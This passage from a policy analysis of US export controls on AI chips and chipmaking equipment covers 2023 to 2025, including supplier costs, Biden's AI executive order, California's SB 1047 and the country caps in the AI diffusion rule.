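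BIS dealt with these models in its October 2023 equipment rule. A foreign machine bound for China normally falls under US law if American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value. BIS lowered that threshold to zero for these models when they were bound for an advanced chip factory, so a single American part was enough to bring a machine under US law. It made an exception if the exporting country had its own controls on the machine. In September 2024 the Dutch government began licensing these models, which returned the decision from the US to the Netherlands. The threat of direct American regulation gave the Dutch a good reason to write their own rule, although they had security concerns too. Other differences between the allies' controls remained, and the MATCH Act, a later bill in Congress, was meant to remove them.

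### The package of December 2024

China had responded to the equipment controls by funding its own toolmakers and building alternative suppliers. BIS had acknowledged in 2023 that its restrictions might give Chinese companies an opening. On 2 December 2024 it issued another pair of rules, aimed partly at those companies. The rules took effect that day, though companies had until 31 December to comply with some parts, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Semiconductor Production* (2024).

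The first target was high-bandwidth memory. Manufacturers stack memory chips and place the stack right beside the processor, which allows a very wide connection between the two. Nearly all of the world's supply comes from SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, so a Chinese company that designs its own AI chip has trouble finding suitable memory.

BIS required a licence for stacks with a memory bandwidth density (bandwidth divided by area) above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A typical HBM3 stack carries about 819 gigabytes per second on little more than 110 square millimetres, a density of around 7. The limit therefore covered far more than the newest products, though BIS allowed some sales of stacks with densities below 3.3 without a licence under strict conditions.

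High-bandwidth memory already packaged with a processor was subject to the rules for that processor. A Chinese company could therefore still buy an H20 with 96 gigabytes of this memory attached, even though it could not freely buy stacks for its own chips.

BIS also wrote two new foreign direct product rules. One covered listed kinds of foreign-made chipmaking equipment bound for China and other embargoed countries. The other covered a wider range of goods for certain organisations on the Entity List, which BIS marked with a "Footnote 5". Both could apply to a machine because of the chips inside it. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) points out that those chips could not exist without American technology, software or tools. Almost every modern machine contains chips, so the rules could cover most foreign chipmaking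 equipment of the listed kinds.

Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) counts 140 additions to the Entity List. BIS applied the stricter Footnote 5 treatment to nine of them and to seven organisations already listed. It also removed three companies from a programme that lets trusted foreign plants receive controlled goods without individual licences. Sellers had asked BIS to identify the Chinese factories and toolmakers that concerned it, and the additions partly met that request.

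The new equipment rules exempted shipments from more than 30 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which BIS expected to control such exports themselves. South Korea and Taiwan were not exempt. The arrangement extended the bargain BIS had offered the Dutch, under which a government that wrote adequate controls could spare its companies from the American ones.

Two smaller changes closed other gaps. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists eight new and eight revised control list entries for memory, equipment and related software. BIS also clarified that a software key, the code that unlocks or renews a program, needs a licence whenever the program does. This matters for chip-design software, which a customer may have installed but cannot keep using without a new key.

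China retaliated by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and restricting graphite, according to Holland & Knight (2024).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had also changed its reasons for the controls. In 2022 it had written about AI mainly as a tool of the Chinese state. Now it warned that advanced AI could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks. Frontier safety rules address the same dangers, which would be just as serious if a model were built in the United States, but BIS used them to justify restricting memory sales to China.

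### Rule, redesign and new rule

When export limits are precise, a company can use them to design a chip that it can still sell. After BIS limited connection speed, Nvidia slowed its chips' connections. When BIS later limited arithmetic performance, Nvidia reduced that and kept the fast memory. Both changes were legal. A vague standard such as "roughly as good as the A100", which BIS had used in its August 2022 letter to Nvidia, is harder to design around, but sellers cannot be sure which chips it covers and officials have more room for arbitrary decisions.

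The redesigns do not show that the limits failed. For the H800, Nvidia reduced the connection speed, a loss that engineers could partly work around. For the H20, it gave up about 85 per cent of the H100's arithmetic performance. The second rule targeted training much better than the first, though it still allowed a chip that was very useful for running models.

A fixed limit also becomes stricter without any action by BIS. At the rate of improvement Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, a chip that matches today's best would have less than 40 per cent of the leading chip's 16-bit speed two years later. They estimated a 23.6-fold performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips before the rules were eased.

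In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) looked for a way to regulate groups of chips instead. It asked engineers whether a set of up to 256 chips could work together at full speed while exchanging no more than one gigabyte per second with anything outside the set. Each chip would use a cryptographic signature to prove that it belonged to the set. BIS could then exempt even powerful chips, because a buyer could not link thousands of them to train a frontier model. The idea brought back a limit on connection speed, this time one low enough to make large training runs impractical. It would work only if buyers could not disable the limit, so BIS asked for designs that would be hard to circumvent.

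BIS could make all of these changes without a vote in Congress, and the December 2024 rule was in force the day it came out. But the agency could be slow to react. The rule that covered the A800 took effect about a year after Chinese suppliers began offering the chip. BIS had spent that time studying the controls, consulting technical advisers and talking to allies. It also issued rules before dealing with objections to them, and was still working through public comments on the two October 2023 rules when it issued the December 2024 rule.

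## Who is bound and who pays: chip sellers, foreign buyers and American AI developers

Although the chip rules of 2022 to 2024 targeted China, they legally bind mostly Americans. A distributor in California who knowingly ships H100s to Shanghai without a licence risks prison, while the main consequence for the buyer is not getting the chips. The rules don't limit how many of the same chips American AI developers can buy.

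### Duty, loss and freedom

At the end of 2024, the chip and equipment rules treated the main groups like this:

| Group | Legal duty | What it loses | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chip and equipment makers | Get a licence for controlled sales to China and other listed countries | Chinese customers | Sell freely at home |
| Foreign foundries and toolmakers | The same, where their goods fall under US law | Chinese customers | Sell goods outside US law |
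| American engineers and other "US persons" | Get a licence before helping advanced chip factories in China | That work | Work elsewhere |
| Buyers in China | Get a licence to resell controlled chips | New advanced chips, memory and machines | Use the chips they have, or rent others abroad |
| American cloud companies | Get a licence to ship controlled chips to listed countries | Little | Rent computing power to Chinese customers |
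| American AI developers | None for training or releasing a model | Nothing | Train and release what they like |

Buyers in China are bound because the licence requirement also covers transfers within the country. If a cloud company in Shanghai resells its H100s to a firm in Beijing, it needs a US licence. American officials have little power to arrest anyone in Shanghai, so their main threat is the Entity List. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on it. The committee needs reasonable cause to believe that an organisation threatens national security or foreign policy interests. It can add a name by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

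Chinese buyers kept the chips they already had. The 2022 rule let sellers repair lawfully exported chips and update the chips' software, unless they were used in supercomputers.

An American AI developer that ships H100s to its own data centre in the United Arab Emirates is an exporter, and from November 2023 it needed a licence, which BIS would presume to approve. But no chip rule required it to seek permission for the model it then trained on those chips, and it could publish the model's weights for anyone in China to download. The controls therefore bind American sellers, but among AI developers they bind mostly foreigners, since the only developers cut off from chips are foreign or foreign-owned.

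### What listings cost American suppliers

Sellers lose customers because of the controls. The best-known attempt to measure this loss is *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report that was revised in February 2025 as *Securing Technological Leadership?* with the same headline figures. It examines what happened to American suppliers when BIS put one of their Chinese customers on a restricted list, which could be the Entity List, a separate list of military users, or the milder Unverified List, for buyers whose legitimacy BIS has been unable to confirm. It uses a commercial database of supply relationships to identify who sold to whom.

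For share prices, they had 250 such events between 2010 and 2022, affecting 156 suppliers. They used an event study, which compares a share's actual return with the return one would have expected without the news:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

The expected return is estimated from how the share previously moved with the whole market and with certain groups of shares, such as those of small companies. If a share was expected to rise 1 per cent on a given day but fell 1 per cent, its abnormal return was −2 per cent. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the daily abnormal returns.

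Suppliers' average cumulative abnormal return was −2.5 per cent in the 20 days after a listing. The listing probably caused the fall, since most of it came in the first few days and there was no significant fall in the ten days before. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, which multiplied by 156 suppliers gives a total of about $130 billion. The total is rough because it counts each supplier once, even if several of its customers went on the lists.

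After a customer was listed, suppliers had 8.6 per cent lower revenue and 6.6 per cent fewer employees than similar exporters to China. Their operating profit fell by a quarter of its usual level, and banks charged them more for loans and lent for shorter periods. Their capital investment did not fall significantly. These estimates may be slightly high because, where a customer was listed several times, Crosignani and colleagues generally kept the case only if the supplier's shares had fallen most at the first listing. Including the 17 excluded cases gave similar but noisier results.

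Suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list. They ended 50 to 75 per cent more of these relationships than comparable companies, and started 60 to 68 per cent fewer new ones with Chinese customers. They may have feared that an unlisted customer would pass goods on to a listed one. One commenter on the 2022 chip rule similarly warned the Bureau of Industry and Security that firms unfamiliar with the rule's details might hold back legitimate exports out of caution. The suppliers had not made up for the lost customers with new business in the United States or allied countries three years later. The listed Chinese companies adjusted better because they found new suppliers at home and apparently bought more from existing ones outside the United States.

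Some of the loss reached ordinary investors. Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, in *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, found that mutual funds holding affected suppliers' shares had lower and more volatile returns.

### What the $130 billion does not measure

*US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis*, from the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, attributes the $130 billion loss to "the new controls". But the study behind that figure measures reactions to company listings, most of which predate the October 2022 chip rule. Unlike a company listing, that rule tightened the treatment of 28 organisations already on the Entity List and restricted certain products for a whole country. The affected suppliers also included many makers of industrial machinery and other electronics.

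The market for AI chips was also unusual, because ChatGPT was creating enormous demand elsewhere just as Nvidia lost Chinese orders for its best chips. Nvidia could therefore replace those customers much more easily than a telecoms parts maker could replace Huawei, since such a company may have nobody else to sell to. But the rule closed off a whole country instead of one customer, so a company without such demand could have lost more than the 2.5 per cent suggests. It is impossible to tell from the study which effect was larger. The study also doesn't estimate the value of the security benefits, and without that estimate nobody can say whether they justified the cost.

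### Research spending after the chip rule

A more direct test is Andreas Schumacher's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It covers the 30 companies that were in the main American index of semiconductor shares in September 2024, and classifies them as affected or unaffected by the 2019 Huawei listing and the October 2022 rule based on their statements on earnings calls. It then compares their research and development spending in the two years before and after each event, weighting companies equally so that the largest do not dominate.

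| | Affected companies | Unaffected companies |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending after the 2019 Huawei listing | about +30% | about +30% |
| Patent filings after the 2019 Huawei listing | +21% | +12% |
| Research spending after the October 2022 rule | +68% | +27% |

Patent offices publish filings with an 18-month delay, so he could not yet count patents for the later period.

The CSIS evidence does not show that the 2022 rule encouraged research. BIS restricted the products that AI data centres needed, so the affected companies were also those that gained most from the AI boom. CSIS itself offers the boom as an explanation, along with government subsidies and the companies' large market shares. Nvidia might have spent even more on research if it had been free to sell H100s in China. The sample may also understate the harm from the controls, because a company that they had badly damaged could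 have dropped out of the index before September 2024. The earnings calls are weak evidence, since few executives would tell investors that their company was becoming less innovative.

The New York Fed and CSIS results are more compatible than they first appear. After a listing, suppliers lost revenue and cut jobs but maintained capital investment, and after the Huawei listing, chip companies maintained research spending. Companies seem to have protected their long-term plans and cut elsewhere, which is encouraging for the controls, at least during a boom.

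CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warns that losing Chinese market share could eventually deprive American companies of the revenue they need to develop their next generation of products. CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* suggests that within a few years the damage to American industry may harm security more than the controls help it. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank that generally favours technology companies' freedom to trade, uses economic modelling to argue that the controls reduce chipmakers' revenue, research and jobs. These are forecasts, and as of late 2024 companies' research budgets showed no sign of the predicted damage.

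### What the companies wanted

In July 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, accepted that national security required some controls, as long as they were "narrowly tailored and multilateral", according to Export Compliance Daily (2023). Its main objection was that losing markets leaves companies less money to design new chips, because a design costs about the same however many chips they sell. The association pointed out that chips were the country's fifth-largest export in 2022, worth $61.1 billion, and that only the drug industry spent a larger share of its sales on research.

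The demand for multilateral controls arises because foreign competitors take the orders if only American companies have to stop selling. A member of Congress forwarded a constituent's complaint that foreign and even Chinese products would fill the gap left by the 2022 rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls and had narrowed some provisions. The Bureau could hardly dismiss that concern, because the 2018 Act treats American leadership in science and manufacturing as part of national security.

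Among chip sellers, Nvidia had the most to lose, and it designed the A800, H800 and H20 so that it could keep selling to China. This preserved much of its Chinese business, but BIS could restrict each new chip in turn. BIS restricted the H20 in 2025, and Nvidia took a large charge against its earnings.

Export controls could help or hurt cloud companies, depending on the rule. Covington notes that the October 2023 rule left them free to rent computing power to Chinese customers, and a Chinese company that could not buy H100s had a new reason to rent them. But a rule restricting such rentals would directly take customers away from cloud companies. They already faced the burden of licences for new data centres in the Gulf, and the AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have made that burden much heavier.

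### Do American AI developers gain?

American developers could benefit from the controls in two ways. The first is chip supply, because when advanced chips are scarce, every H100 that Nvidia cannot sell in China is available to someone else. This gain was limited because Nvidia kept making chips for the Chinese market. One of them, the H20, was far less powerful than an H100 but used as much advanced silicon. As long as Nvidia could sell such chips, the controls weakened what China received without freeing much factory capacity. In January 2026, BIS addressed this supply problem by requiring sellers to certify that their Chinese sales would not delay American orders.

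American developers could also gain from weaker competition. A Chinese company that trains on slower chips has to buy more of them or settle for a smaller model, which may leave more customers for OpenAI or Anthropic. It is uncertain how much this helped American developers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article critical of the race argument, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. The gap might have narrowed faster without the controls, but American developers had not won a secure lead.

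American AI developers also take on some risk, because they will eventually get worse chips if chipmakers do lose money for research. But that risk is distant and uncertain, while a safety rule would take up a developer's staff and time immediately. Unlike a chipmaker, an American AI company can support chip controls on China without giving up anything it currently has.

### Rules that ignore how dangerous a model is

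Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, calls the chip controls the "toothier part" of American frontier AI regulation. That is fair in that they carry criminal penalties and affect who can train a large model. But they are an odd way to govern AI, because none of the duties they impose depends on how dangerous a model is.

Suppose a Chinese company wants 5,000 H100s to train a translation model, and an American company wants the same number to train a model that could help design a virus. The Chinese company would almost certainly fail to get the chips, while the American company could buy them without telling the government what it planned to do. The chip rules would apply to the American company in the same way whether it tested its model for a year or released it untested the next day.

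A safety rule might ask more of AI developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists safeguards for which only the developer of a frontier model can take the main responsibility, including checking training data for security weaknesses, watching for illicit use, publishing information about risks and giving the government a model to test before release. The chip rules of 2022 to 2024 require none of these steps, even though Ball's proposal is itself far from heavy regulation, since developers would opt in to private oversight in exchange for protection from some lawsuits.

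A defender of the controls could answer that computing power is a reasonable proxy for danger, because the most capable models have needed the most chips. But computing power is a better guide to which developers to watch than to whether a particular model is safe. Caputo also argues that the proxy becomes less reliable as developers improve models by letting them reason longer before answering, instead of by training them at greater scale. The H20, for instance, stayed outside the 2023 limits even though its fast memory suited it to long reasoning.

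Export law can in principle apply to models as well as chips. BIS tried to control the export of some model weights in January 2025, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic's two most advanced models.

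## Frontier safety rules from 2022 to January 2025

While BIS was writing its chip rules, other officials tried to place obligations on the companies that train frontier models. By January 2025 they had produced a set of promises, an executive order, two draft federal regulations and a California bill. Only the executive order ever placed a legal obligation on a frontier developer, and the order lasted less than fifteen months.

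### The commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to voluntary commitments. They promised to test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, let outsiders take part in the testing, guard unreleased model weights against theft, and publish what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies joined in September, including Nvidia. Nvidia could not be fined for breaking these promises, but it was legally bound by the new chip rule, which the government applied to it ahead of schedule in late October. From then on, Nvidia needed a licence to ship an H800 chip to Shanghai, and anyone who wilfully shipped one without a licence risked prison.

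The promises covered only models more powerful than the best ones then available, and each company judged for itself whether it had kept them. Because they were voluntary, they fail the first test of a binding rule. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, which might include breaking a public promise, but that sanction is weak and indirect. The companies said they would keep the promises until regulation on the same subjects came into force. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) lists the promises, along with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, among the steps that preceded President Biden's order that autumn.

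### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, less than two weeks after BIS announced its second round of chip rules. Most of the order gave tasks to federal agencies, but section 4.2 applied to companies. Its authority came from the Defense Production Act. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, describes the act as a Cold War-era law that gives presidents powers to ensure national defence.

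The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or intended to. These are large, general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. A company had to tell the government about:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers
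- who held the model's weights and how they were guarded
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done in response

Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, companies had to report any tests they had run of a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence events, or copy itself. The chip rules had no similar reporting requirement.

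The order also needed a way to identify the models it covered. Until the Commerce Department chose another threshold, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This counts all the arithmetic done during training, whereas TPP measures how fast a single chip can work. If H100s run at 40 per cent of their dense 16-bit speed, a realistic rate for a large training run, then:

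10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

A developer with 30,000 H100s would need a little over three months to pass the general threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, and the same chips would pass it in under two and a half hours.

Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them if the machines were in one data centre, had fast connections and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. The order did not specify whether to count 16-bit or 8-bit operations, a problem that TPP avoids. The threshold equals about 101,000 H100s when counting 16-bit operations, but only half as many when counting 8-bit operations.

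The order passed the first test because reporting was compulsory. In January 2024 the White House said that the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from developers of the most powerful systems. The order also passed the second test, though the Act's maximum penalty for wilfully withholding information is $10,000 and a year in prison, compared with $1 million and 20 years under export law. Enforcement is hard to judge because the reports were confidential and no company is known to have faced a penalty. The order was weakest on the fourth test because any president can revoke an executive order.

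The order also required much less than a full safety rule might. A developer could report that its model gave useful help with a biological weapon and then legally release the model. The order's supporters did not think it would hold the US back in competing with China. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), from CNAS, a Washington security think tank, describes keeping America's competitive advantage in AI as one of the order's two goals, alongside safety and privacy.

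### The reporting rule of September 2024

In September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation to make these reports quarterly. A company would say whether it had a computing cluster above the size limit, had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

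The procedure was slower than for chips. The 2018 Act exempts export controls from the usual comment process, but the exemption did not cover this rule, which would have required American companies to report on their work at home. BIS took comments until 11 October and had not issued a final rule when Biden left office. The rule would have carried the Defense Production Act's penalties, but it fails the first test because it was still a draft and not binding.

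### Identity checks for cloud customers

The other federal draft dealt with a gap in the chip rules, which let a Chinese developer rent chips that it could not buy. The idea predated those rules. According to Arnold & Porter (2024), President Trump ordered the Commerce Department on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. He was concerned that foreign hackers could rent American servers for an attack and move to new ones before investigators caught up. Biden's 2023 order extended the plan to foreign resellers and to the training of large AI models.

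The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, published on 29 January 2024, set out the resulting proposal. American cloud providers would have to collect the name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses of everyone opening an account, including Americans, since otherwise they could not tell which customers were foreign. If the customer was a company in Shanghai, the provider would then verify the identity of the company and of any foreign person who controlled it or owned at least 25 per cent of it, and keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

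Foreign resellers would have to make the same checks, and the American provider would have 30 days to cut off any reseller that did not. The provider would also have to certify each year that its procedures were up to date. If it knew, or should have known, that a foreign customer could use its service to train a large model that could be used for cyberattacks, it would have to report the customer and the training run to the government.

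The report alone would not have stopped the training. The Commerce Department could have restricted or banned accounts, but only after finding that a foreign person or country was linked to malicious cyber activity. A Chinese laboratory that trained a commercial chatbot and did no hacking could therefore have kept renting computing power.

Biden's order had also left a loophole. Its temporary definition of a reportable model required both 10^26 operations of training and a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. A customer could therefore complete 10^26 operations without a report in about 29 days, using a cluster just under that size at 40 per cent of its peak. BIS planned to publish its own technical conditions and update them. BIS also excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies, as several commenters had asked, so a Chinese customer of a subsidiary in Singapore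 might have avoided the checks unless the subsidiary counted as a reseller.

The rule was aimed at foreigners, but American companies would have done most of the work of complying with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that it would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms and cost them a combined $270,672 to $171.7 million a year. For the high figures, the bureau assumed that every telecommunications reseller in the country also sells cloud services, which is unlikely. Even the highest cost estimate is less than half of the $400 million in sales that Nvidia said it might lose because of the August 2022 letter.

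BIS counted the cost of paperwork but not of lost customers. Some commenters had warned that the power to restrict accounts would drive foreign customers to cloud companies outside the United States. Others thought skilled hackers would get around identity checks. The first objection is a commercial version of the race argument. It had some force for ordinary cloud services, which many foreign companies offered, but it was weaker for large AI training runs, because in 2024 few foreign providers could offer tens of thousands of advanced chips.

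Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the New Rules Regulating Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) notes that the rule would not have been part of the export control regulations. Both presidents' orders had told the Commerce Department to propose it for public comment, so it could not take effect on publication as a chip rule can. Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* told clients that the draft created no immediate obligations.

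The proposed rule on identity checks for cloud customers and AI reporting did not take effect during Biden's term. Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and BIS had not finished the rule by January 2025. In May 2026 AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as proposed but not enacted, in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The AI reporting part lost its legal basis when Trump revoked Biden's order, but the identity checks still rest on Trump's own 2021 order, which a March 2026 presidential notice published by GovInfo cites among the measures against foreign cyberattacks.

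BIS has not explained why it stopped work on the cloud rule. Lack of time is only part of the reason, since the same office proposed a ban on Chinese technology in internet-connected cars in September 2024 and completed it in January 2025. The cloud rule would have passed the first two tests if BIS had finished it, with civil and criminal penalties under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It would have been less certain to pass the fourth, because the Commerce Secretary could have exempted providers that had good safeguards against abuse.

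### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced a bill that went much further than the federal drafts. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. In its final form, it would have required their developers to:

- write, publish and follow a safety plan
- be able to shut down every copy of the model under their control
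- assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack, and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours

The bill also protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer, including Americans, who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Its most important difference from the federal drafts was the duty to hold back a dangerous model.

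Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation that caused serious harm or imminently threatened it, and up to 30 per cent for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million in compute, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. SB 1047 would have done better on the fourth test than the chip controls do, because no agency could have suspended a statute overnight.

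The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. In August Wiener accepted amendments that removed a proposed new state agency, dropped criminal penalties for false statements and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Both houses then approved it by roughly three to one. Its supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern AI, and Elon Musk, who owned an AI company. Anthropic said the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress.

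Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so it fails the first test despite its strong design. In his veto message, he objected to judging a model's danger by its size and cost. He argued that small specialized models could be just as harmful, and that a law ignoring them might give the public a false sense of security. He did not mention China. Newsom was right that training compute is only a rough guide to danger, but covering small models too would have burdened far more companies.

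### China and the other objections

Critics of SB 1047 had several objections unrelated to China, and one of the main ones concerned open models. A developer that publishes its weights cannot recall them, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the bill would discourage such releases and so harm universities and small companies. The amendments eased this concern by limiting the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled. They also made anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model responsible for the result. But the original developer would still have had to consider what others might do with its weights.

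The bill also left a crucial standard vague. It required "reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risks, but there was no accepted test for when a model was too dangerous to release. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, complained that the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected harms people were already suffering.

OpenAI mainly argued that the federal government should make such rules, citing national security and American competitiveness, which brought in the rivalry with China. It added that the bill might drive engineers out of California. Marc Andreessen, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, had been blunter in a June 2023 essay, calling Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk the technology posed.

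The argument that regulation would let China get ahead was already familiar in federal debates. *Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 article in the newsletter Navigating AI Risks, traces it through earlier disputes over technology. Mark Zuckerberg had told Congress at a privacy hearing that American companies risked falling behind Chinese ones in areas such as facial recognition, and a trade association for large tech companies had used a similar argument against antitrust bills. On AI, the article quotes Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who wanted to wait until something bad happened before regulating: "Trust me, China is not busy stopping things because of regulation." He repeated his opposition to regulation when the White House published its nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

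Schmidt was wrong about China. As Navigating AI Risks points out, a 2022 Chinese regulation required companies to submit security assessments of their recommendation algorithms, and the government was drafting strict content rules for chatbots. These rules protect the state's control of information more than they protect the public from dangerous models, but they still slow developers down. The article also argues that the chip controls had made the American lead secure enough to allow for regulation. That was too confident, given how much Chinese models narrowed the gap over the next two years.

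Some politicians cited competition with China without opposing safety rules. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said "We don't want to let China get ahead of us" but called for safety in the same sentence. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a plan that combined licences for developers of advanced models with export controls against China. The export controls already existed, but the licensing plan never became law. In May 2024 a group led by Schumer recommended $32 billion a year for AI research and development and left congressional committees to draft safety rules. The committees produced no frontier safety law before the session ended.

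### The revocation of 20 January 2025

The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's AI order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda and gave no separate reason for the one on AI. Three days later, he signed another order making American dominance in AI official policy. The new administration was clearly motivated in part by rivalry, but also by partisan hostility to Biden's programme and a general dislike of regulation.

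The revocation of Biden's order removed the basis for the reports on large training runs, but Caputo notes that many of the rules the order had called for stayed in place until agencies could rescind them. The chip controls, including the AI diffusion rule that BIS had issued a week earlier, remained in force because they rested on the 2018 Act and not on the order.

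## The AI diffusion rule and its rescission

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI diffusion rule. Until then, buyers in most countries could get American AI chips without a licence unless they had a parent company in China or another embargoed country. The new rule required a licence to send the most powerful chips anywhere in the world and set out who was exempt.

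Harithas (2025), in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, describes the diffusion rule as a shift from simply restricting exports to China and a few other countries to also controlling how many chips a country could import, where the chips could go and how their owners had to secure them. The rule affected buyers in friendly countries and American cloud companies, and it was the first chip rule to restrict what American AI developers could do with their own models.

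Companies had until 15 May to comply. BIS explained in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that the 2018 Act calls for predictable rules and that it wanted to give companies time to comment. The stockpiling it had feared in 2022 was less of a risk now that China was under strict controls, but the delay let the next administration decide whether anyone would have to comply.

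### Three groups of countries

The rule sorted the world into three groups, which Perkins Coie lists in full:

| Group | Members | Strongest data-centre chips |
|---|---|---|
| Allies | The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, France and Germany | No licence, but the buyer signs a certificate |
| Middle group | All other countries, including Poland, Israel, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Licence, with approval presumed up to a national cap |
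| Embargoed countries | China, Russia and 20 others, plus Macau | Licence, with denial presumed |

As in the 2023 rule, a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary counted as Chinese. The list put ten of the European Union's 27 members in the allied group and the other 17, including Poland, Portugal and Greece, in the middle one.

Even allied buyers had some obligations. According to the rule text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a German company, for example, had to certify that it would not, without permission, resell its chips to a company from outside the allied group or rent them to one for training the most advanced models.

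### The caps and the ways around them

For each middle-group country, BIS set a cap of 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. In H100s, that comes to:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 chips

BIS would presume approval of licences until a country reached its cap and refuse them after that. A government could double the cap by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and technology security.

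Small orders did not count towards the cap. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. All companies with the same ultimate parent shared one allowance, so a large firm could not get more by ordering through subsidiaries. The White House (2025) said the overwhelming majority of chip orders were below this limit, especially those from universities and hospitals.

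Data centre operators could apply for a trusted status that exempted them from the national cap. The status had two forms. Universal status was for companies based in the United States or an allied country, and let them build in any country outside the embargoed group. These companies could put no more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside the allied countries, though, and no more than 7 per cent in any one non-allied country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

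National status covered one company in one country and was open to any company not based in an embargoed country. Its allowance rose each quarter, from 633 million TPP (roughly 40,000 H100s) at the start of 2025 to about 5.1 billion TPP (roughly 320,000 H100s) in 2027.

### A country that wants 100,000 H100s

Suppose that companies in Poland wanted 100,000 H100s in total. This comes to 1,582,400,000 TPP, about twice the national cap. They would have had several options:

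- **Ordinary licences.** These would cover about 49,900 chips.
- **An agreement with Washington.** The doubled cap of 1.58 billion TPP would cover 99,848 chips, and the companies could buy the remaining 152 as small orders.
- **Small orders alone.** It would take 59 unrelated buyers, nearly all using their full allowance in the same year.
- **A Polish company with national status.** It could hold all 100,000 chips by the last quarter of 2025, when its allowance reached 1,582,500,000 TPP. But the guidelines made this status depend on an agreement between the two governments.
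- **An American cloud company with universal status.** If 100,000 H100s could be at most 7 per cent of its computing power, it would need the equivalent of about 1.43 million worldwide, including at least 714,000 in the United States.

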